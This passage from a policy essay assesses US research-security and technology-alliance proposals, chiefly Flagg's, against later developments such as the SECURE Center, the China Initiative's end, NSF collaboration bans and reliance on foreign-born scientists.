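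Allies do sometimes accept costly restrictions. Kliman and colleagues recommended that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands jointly limit sales of chipmaking equipment to China. Washington imposed its own controls in October 2022, and the other two governments followed in 2023. But a small agreement was enough because only a few countries make that equipment. Getting twenty governments to restrict a technology they can all produce would be much harder.

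The allies also have reasons to doubt Washington. In 2025 the United States raised tariffs on Japan, South Korea and the EU, which are among the partners it would need most. American programs can also lose their funding. Congress funded a national center for chip research in 2022, and the Trump administration later cut most of the money for Natcast, the nonprofit created to run it. A government considering a ten-year joint program should take that risk into account.

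### Two proposals from 2026

*A Networked Leapfrog Strategy to Recapture Technology Leadership* (Mazarr, 2026), written for the American research organization RAND, is closer to Flagg's views than most writing about competition with China. Mazarr argues that the United States needs to stay among the best and keep any rival from gaining a lasting monopoly, but doesn't need to dominate any field.

Mazarr proposes skipping the current generation of technology. China's factories and supply chains give it such an advantage in solar panels, for example, that trying to win back the industry would be a waste. He would instead fund many risky experiments in search of a successor to the solar panel, so that China's factories would matter less. He suggests similar efforts in chips, mobile networks, medical diagnostics and manufacturing.

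Mazarr imagines an American fund of $50 billion or $100 billion, which Japan, South Korea, EU countries and others could double or triple. Members would share costs and benefits, somewhat as European countries do at CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva. Another model is NATO's Innovation Fund, which invests about €1 billion in security technology, although the United States isn't an investor.

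Mazarr acknowledges the risks. China could steal the fund's results through whichever member has the weakest computer security, and the United States would give up the chance to keep a discovery for itself. International technology projects have also failed more often than they have succeeded. Mazarr argues that jointly funding experiments is easier than jointly developing a technology. That is plausible, but the members would still have to agree on who owns a valuable result.

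Mazarr supplies the budget and the mechanism that Flagg's alliance proposals lack. He wants allies because China is too big for the United States to match alone, while Flagg would want them even if China were weaker, because so much good research happens in other countries. He would also include Persian Gulf states, which don't fit her idea of an alliance of democracies.

The White House report of July 2026 shares much of Flagg's diagnosis. Kratsios writes that companies now spend about $700 billion a year on R&D, more than three times as much as government and universities combined, and that federal policy hasn't caught up. He concedes that "No nation, however powerful, can lead in every domain." He argues that the United States should extend its lead in some technologies, should only prevent an adversary from dominating others, and can leave less important ones to partners. This resembles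 Flagg's idea of leading, following or watching, except that she was writing about domestic consortia and he is writing about whole technologies.

But the goal is still American "dominance" in the technologies that matter most, and partners appear mainly as markets for American platforms. Kratsios differs most clearly from Flagg on the machines that print advanced chips. He regrets that Americans pioneered much of the technology but the only company that can make the machines is in Europe. Flagg would count that company, which is Dutch, as part of the alliance's strength, and someone who sees it as an American loss will have trouble persuading the Dutch to pool their research.

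### What Washington has adopted

Several of Flagg and Harris's 2020 recommendations have partial counterparts in current policy.

| Recommendation | Closest counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| A White House framework that covers all research funders | Kratsios's report, which addresses government, companies, universities and philanthropy | Foreign partners have a minor role |
| An open service that scans research worldwide | "Gap maps" that compare agencies' grants with unsolved problems | The instructions don't mention foreign research |
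| An inventory of research infrastructure | Agencies are to assess their needs for facilities and computing in their 2028 budget requests | No plan to share facilities with allies |
| Federal money to match state research funding | A preference for projects that states, companies or foreign partners help fund | No new matching program for state priorities |
| Research programs with allies and fewer export barriers | The AUKUS license exemption | Three countries, and only defense trade |

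The gap maps and the preference for shared funding come from a memo attached to the White House report, and agencies have only begun to plan for them. Flagg also does not deserve credit for all of this. Many people were making similar proposals in 2020, and the AUKUS exemption looks more like the conditional bargain that Kliman and colleagues described than anything she wrote.

Policy has moved closer to the domestic recommendations than to the international ones. A July 2025 article in Issues in Science and Technology's *Research Security* collection still criticizes the United States for concentrating on keeping sensitive technology from adversaries and neglecting its own ability to work with other countries.

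## Open research, security and talent

Flagg thinks the United States can have both open and secure research, because different institutions can do each. Flagg and Harris want universities, and basic research generally, to stay as open to the world as possible. Sensitive work would go to government laboratories, such as the Energy Department's national laboratories and the Pentagon's 60 or more labs. People and projects would move between the universities and the government laboratories.

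Suppose a professor studies how certain crystals respond to infrared light, with students from five countries, and publishes everything. One crystal turns out to make an excellent missile sensor. Under this scheme, the professor moves that part of the project to a national laboratory while the rest of the group keeps publishing. Later, the laboratory transfers the sensor to a company without a long patent dispute. Flagg and Harris want federal money to reward such transfers. They dislike the pressure on universities to do more applied work, file patents and start companies, because it makes both openness and security harder to maintain.

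The idea goes back at least to 1985, when President Reagan directed that fundamental research, meaning basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish, should stay unrestricted as far as possible. If national security required control, the government should classify the information. Cost is another reason to keep secure work in a few places. Donovan (2026), in *Protecting America's S&T Ecosystem*, cites an estimate by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, that security could roughly double the cost of a university research program.

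But somebody has to notice when a project becomes sensitive. Donovan, who used to work on research security at the White House, writes that the NSF and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) have no officials authorized to classify new secrets. They can refer a case to another agency, but Donovan has heard that this almost never happens. If the project were classified, the professor's students might not be able to stay on it, since a security clearance normally requires US citizenship.

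In *Reconsidering Research Security*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, the former cochairs of a National Academies roundtable on science and security describe a gap in how the scheme covers startups. A foreign investor can buy into a startup before it licenses a university's technology, and the government has no reason to review the investment because the startup doesn't yet own anything sensitive.

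### Authority, information and trust

*A New Institutional Approach to Research Security in the United States* (Flagg and Arnold, January 2021) examined how the government was protecting research. Flagg and Arnold define research security as stopping foreign actors from acquiring research illegally or in ways that violate prevailing norms, such as through rewards, deception, coercion and theft. They accept that China systematically exploits the openness of American science, and they think some scientists are naive about it, but they argue that federal enforcement can't protect most of the research at risk.

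The US government can attach conditions to its research grants, but other sources fund about 75% of US R&D. Even at universities, the government pays for only about half of the R&D. A scientist who finds the conditions too burdensome can sometimes take private money instead. Separate laws cover foreign investment and exports, but export controls exempt fundamental research.

The 75% figure somewhat overstates the problem. Stealing a trade secret is a federal crime regardless of who funded the research, and companies have their own reasons to guard their knowledge. The harder cases involve conduct that is legal but harmful. For example, a company scientist might take a paid summer post in China and teach a useful technique that nobody had thought to protect. Flagg and Arnold also warn that companies may give away technology for short-term profit.

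The second problem is a lack of information. Few FBI agents or prosecutors have the scientific training to tell which results are worth stealing. According to Donovan, even a cochair of the White House's research security subcommittee lacked the clearance to read some of the relevant intelligence.

Their oldest evidence is on trust, and comes from a 2009 survey of 1,332 scientists by the Federation of American Scientists and the FBI. More than three-quarters said that law enforcement did not understand their work, and most were reluctant to share information with federal officials. Flagg and Arnold admit in an endnote that they found no newer survey. They suspect that trust had fallen since, but the evidence they cite, scientists' protests and activism by technology workers, is fairly indirect. The survey also came nine years before the China Initiative, so it can't measure that program's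 effect on trust.

The roundtable's cochairs give a more recent account in Issues in Science and Technology, based only on their impressions from four years of meetings. Conversations between universities and the FBI went best where the two had already worked together, for instance on security for sports events, and worst where their first contact was a China Initiative investigation. By the end of the four years, the cochairs write, the cultural barriers had begun to fade. That suggests distrust of law enforcement isn't permanent, and that prosecution is a bad way to begin the relationship.

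### After the China Initiative

The Justice Department ended the China Initiative about a year after the brief. Matthew Olsen, who announced the decision, said that grouping cases under that name had helped create a "harmful perception" that the department applied a lower standard to people with ties to China.

Bell's *Federal Policies on Research Security and the Shifting Balance of Legal Liability* lists 11 prominent cases against academics over undisclosed Chinese jobs or funding. Five led to prison sentences and one to probation. Prosecutors dropped two cases, two defendants were acquitted (one on appeal), and one case was still pending. The government won more of these cases than it lost, but Bell chose cases about disclosure, and none of the charges was espionage. In the successful appeal, the judges reasoned that a false statement made after the agencies had awarded the grants couldn't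 have influenced the agencies' decisions.

Espionage cases under the initiative mostly involved government agencies, companies and national laboratories, according to research by CSIS that the roundtable's cochairs cite. This suggests that prosecutors spent too much effort on campuses, but also that moving a project to a national laboratory doesn't make it safe.

The disclosure rules outlasted the initiative and became stricter. A presidential memorandum of January 2021 standardized what applicants for federal grants must disclose. The CHIPS and Science Act then barred federally funded researchers from "malign" foreign talent programs, which recruit scientists on terms that the US government considers harmful, and required signed statements and security training. Bell finds that legal liability has shifted toward individual scientists, because a university that has trained and notified its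 staff has some protection. By Donovan's count, 119 scientists, almost half of those the NIH investigated over foreign interference, lost their jobs as a result. Flagg and Arnold had asked the government to rely less on punishment.

### The clearinghouse and the SECURE Center

Flagg and Arnold proposed a research security clearinghouse that the government would help pay for but not run. Universities, companies, philanthropies and government would lead it together. It would study published information about research around the world and advise scientists on hiring, travel and collaboration. A chemist invited to work with a laboratory abroad could ask the clearinghouse who funds the laboratory and whether it has military ties, without triggering a federal investigation.

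They took the model from cybersecurity. In the National Cyber-Forensics and Training Alliance, founded in 2002, company analysts and federal investigators work together in an unclassified office near Carnegie Mellon University. Companies in many industries also warn one another about attacks through information-sharing centers.

The analogy is useful but imperfect. A bank that reports a malicious internet address loses almost nothing, and other banks can block the address the same day. A chemist who reports doubts about a collaborator is naming a colleague, usually on much weaker evidence. The alliance has also referred thousands of cases to law enforcement, so scientists might see a clearinghouse that copied it closely as punitive.

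The CHIPS and Science Act required the NSF to set up an "information sharing analysis organization" for research security, a term borrowed from cybersecurity. In July 2024 the NSF announced the SECURE Center, which it called a clearinghouse, led by the University of Washington, with a companion analytics program led by Texas A&M University. The idea closely resembles the one in Flagg and Arnold's 2021 brief, but that doesn't establish that they influenced the law. The NSF credits the Act and doesn't mention them, and the cybersecurity model was already familiar in Washington.

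By June 2026 the NSF had invested about $75 million in the two programs (Cimmer, 2026, *Upcoming webinar of interest*), up from the $67 million it first announced.

| | Flagg and Arnold's design | SECURE |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | Universities, companies, philanthropies and government together | Universities, under NSF awards |
| Money | Federal seed funding, perhaps subscriptions later | NSF funding |
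| Main users | Researchers everywhere, including large companies | Universities, nonprofit institutes, small and medium-sized businesses |
| Location | Offices in the busiest research hubs | Five regional centers |
| Role in enforcement | Advice without punishment | No investigations |

Flagg and Arnold wanted a new institution largely because federal rules don't reach privately funded research. The main difference is that SECURE mostly serves universities, where the government already has the most influence, and wasn't built for large companies. Donovan doubts that advice would be enough for companies anyway. Some producers of valuable technology avoid government protection because it is expensive and slow. Donovan would put them under contract and help pay for their security, but accepts that some would refuse.

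It is also hard to keep a center separate from enforcement, even if it says it doesn't investigate. The plans described in Science|Business' *US moves forward with plan for national research security centre* included "identification of bad actors". Since August 2026, NASA has required grant applicants to certify that they have had recent security training. The center was supposed to be a service that scientists consulted freely, but UCLA's *NASA Research Security Training Requirement* (2026) tells researchers that they can meet NASA's requirement with an NSF course on the center's website.

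SECURE came under attack in Congress in the spring of 2026 but was still operating that summer. In August, *News Updates* (2026), from AIRI, an association of independent research institutes, reported that the association's members were taking part in the center's activities.

### The case for tighter controls

On March 10, 2026, John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, asked the NSF to pause SECURE's funding and investigate the universities running it. His letter (Select Committee on China, 2026) lists papers their scientists had written with Chinese military and defense institutions. One University of Washington professor had published almost 100 papers between 2011 and 2025 with researchers from China's "Seven Sons of National Defense", a group of universities close to the military. The professor was also working on projects for the US Department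 of Transportation. Moolenaar wrote that "passive openness is being systematically exploited" and wanted SECURE turned into a national research security center.

Some of his examples are weaker than they sound. He describes a paper that Texas A&M scientists wrote with a Chinese military university as an analysis of GPS data, but his endnotes show that it was about how truck drivers choose routes. Another paper, written with a laboratory that works on armor and hypersonic vehicles, was about a ceramic for dental use. Chinese researchers can read these papers whether or not an American helped write them.

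Moolenaar's stronger point is that people who work together for years pass on methods and judgment that never appear in a paper, and a Chinese weapons laboratory might find these more valuable than the paper. American taxpayers also pay for some of the joint work. He wants universities to vet foreign partners and monitor risky projects, and he wants some collaborations prohibited. Flagg could accept much of the vetting, since her clearinghouse is supposed to help scientists do it.

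In April, Democrats Ro Khanna and Grace Meng defended the center in a letter published by the Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026). They wrote that SECURE was building trust in a fair system and warned against policies that frighten Asian American scientists, but they didn't answer Moolenaar's examples.

Policy has since moved toward banning collaboration. On July 8 the NSF announced that, from October 1, it would ban collaborations on its projects with organizations on US restricted lists. According to the University of Regina's *Research Security Weekly Update* (2026), those lists include hundreds of leading Chinese universities and institutes, and the journal *Science* reported that the rule would end almost all NSF-funded collaboration with Chinese scientists. In October, according to Newsroom America, the Pentagon said all 30 universities it had audited had cut ties with foreign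 entities of concern.

The NSF rule restricts research based on who the partner is, while Flagg and Harris would restrict it mainly based on its sensitivity. Under the rule, a joint project on gene expression would face the same ban as one on missile sensors if the Chinese partner were on a list. A list is easier to enforce, and it doesn't require an NSF official to predict which discoveries will matter to an army. That helps because few officials can make such judgments, but the list also blocks a lot of harmless work.

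### What restrictions cost

Collaboration was already shrinking before the new rule. Simon and Wagner's 2025 paper describes a fall in the number of papers American and Chinese scientists write together. Security rules probably explain part of the fall, but the pandemic also stopped most travel for a while, and Beijing has restricted access to some Chinese research. The number of joint papers doesn't show how much each cause contributed, or how much of the lost work was valuable or risky.

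Donovan is more concerned about what Americans no longer learn. When China was well behind, the United States could limit contact and miss little. Now American scientists need to know what is happening in Chinese laboratories, and the Seven Sons are among the best of these. Donovan also criticizes the proposed SAFE Research Act because a Chinese institute could force federally funded Americans out of a large international project just by joining it.

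Rejecting a scientist can backfire too. If an agency refuses a grant because of someone's foreign ties, the applicant still has the idea and can offer it elsewhere. Donovan's main example, Qian Xuesen, is an extreme one. Qian helped found NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, but the United States detained and deported him in the 1950s over suspected Communist sympathies, and he went on to lead China's missile program. Donovan's other example, the Turkish mathematician Erdal Arıkan, whose work helped Huawei in 5G, left because of poor research funding, not security concerns.

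Restrictions can also disrupt work with allies. In April 2026 the NSF suspended 18 grants at the University of California, Berkeley, over undisclosed foreign funding. Newsday reports that the NSF cited money from China in only one of the suspensions. The other countries included France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, all of which are in Flagg's seven-country sum. The NSF has good reason to want complete disclosure from everyone, but suspending research over money that came partly from allies seems hard to reconcile with an alliance strategy.

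The benefits of restrictions are also hard to measure. Donovan notes that there are few public examples of serious harm from sharing federally funded basic research, but some of the evidence may be classified. In September 2026 Rice University won an NSF grant for what Newsroom America calls the first national survey of research security. The government is now paying for better data than Flagg and Arnold had five years earlier, when they relied on a survey from 2009.

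### Where the scientists come from

Flagg and Harris write that roughly 60% of PhD-level computer scientists and engineers in the US workforce are foreign-born, with India and China the largest sources. Issues in Science and Technology gives a similar figure for 2021, nearly 60%, for the slightly different group of computer and mathematical scientists with doctorates. Foreign-born people were only 19% of the whole science and technology workforce, so US dependence on them is greatest among the most highly trained.

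In her 2020 op-ed for CSET, Flagg tried to reassure readers worried about this. American universities awarded more than 45,000 science and engineering doctorates in 2015. She wrote that US citizens earned over 30,000 of them and that two-thirds of the roughly 15,000 international graduates came from "high-tech, value-aligned nations". Her figure for citizens probably includes permanent residents, because the federal tables count the two groups together.

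Flagg doesn't list the value-aligned nations, and her two-thirds figure looks too high. The Survey of Earned Doctorates, the federal government's annual census of new PhDs, recorded a little over 5,000 Chinese citizens on temporary visas in 2015, nearly all of them in science and engineering. That is about a third of her 15,000, so her figure holds only if almost every country except China is value-aligned, including Iran, which she describes as a concern. It also depends on India, whose citizens earned about 2,200 doctorates. Without them, the share drops to about half, even on this broad count. India was just as important to her seven-country sum.

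Chinese graduates also tend to stay in the United States. A 2022 CSET study found that about 77% of foreigners who earned US science and engineering PhDs between 2000 and 2015 were still in the country in early 2017, including about 90% of Chinese graduates and 87% of Indians. Graduates from rich allied countries go home more often, presumably because they have good jobs waiting there. Replacing Chinese students with the same number of Germans would probably leave the United States with fewer scientists.

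Those rates predate the research cuts and visa restrictions of 2025. Donovan names several scientists who have left since, including an OpenAI researcher who moved to Canada after a green card denial, and reports that as many as 75% of scientists are looking for work abroad. That percentage probably comes from a 2025 poll of *Nature* readers, who chose whether to take part, and many people who consider leaving never do. Researchers usually measure stay rates five or ten years after graduation, so it's too early to know how many of the latest graduates will stay.

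Flagg's position is broader than her op-ed suggests. She and Harris write that America does best when it draws on "the broadest pool of global talent and ideas", and they want to keep research links even with difficult countries. Easier movement among allies would help, but it wouldn't replace the Chinese scientists already in American laboratories. She also doesn't resolve their position by dividing work between universities and laboratories. A Chinese student can do excellent work in an open university group and stay for their whole career, but usually can't join the secure part of the project without becoming an American citizen.
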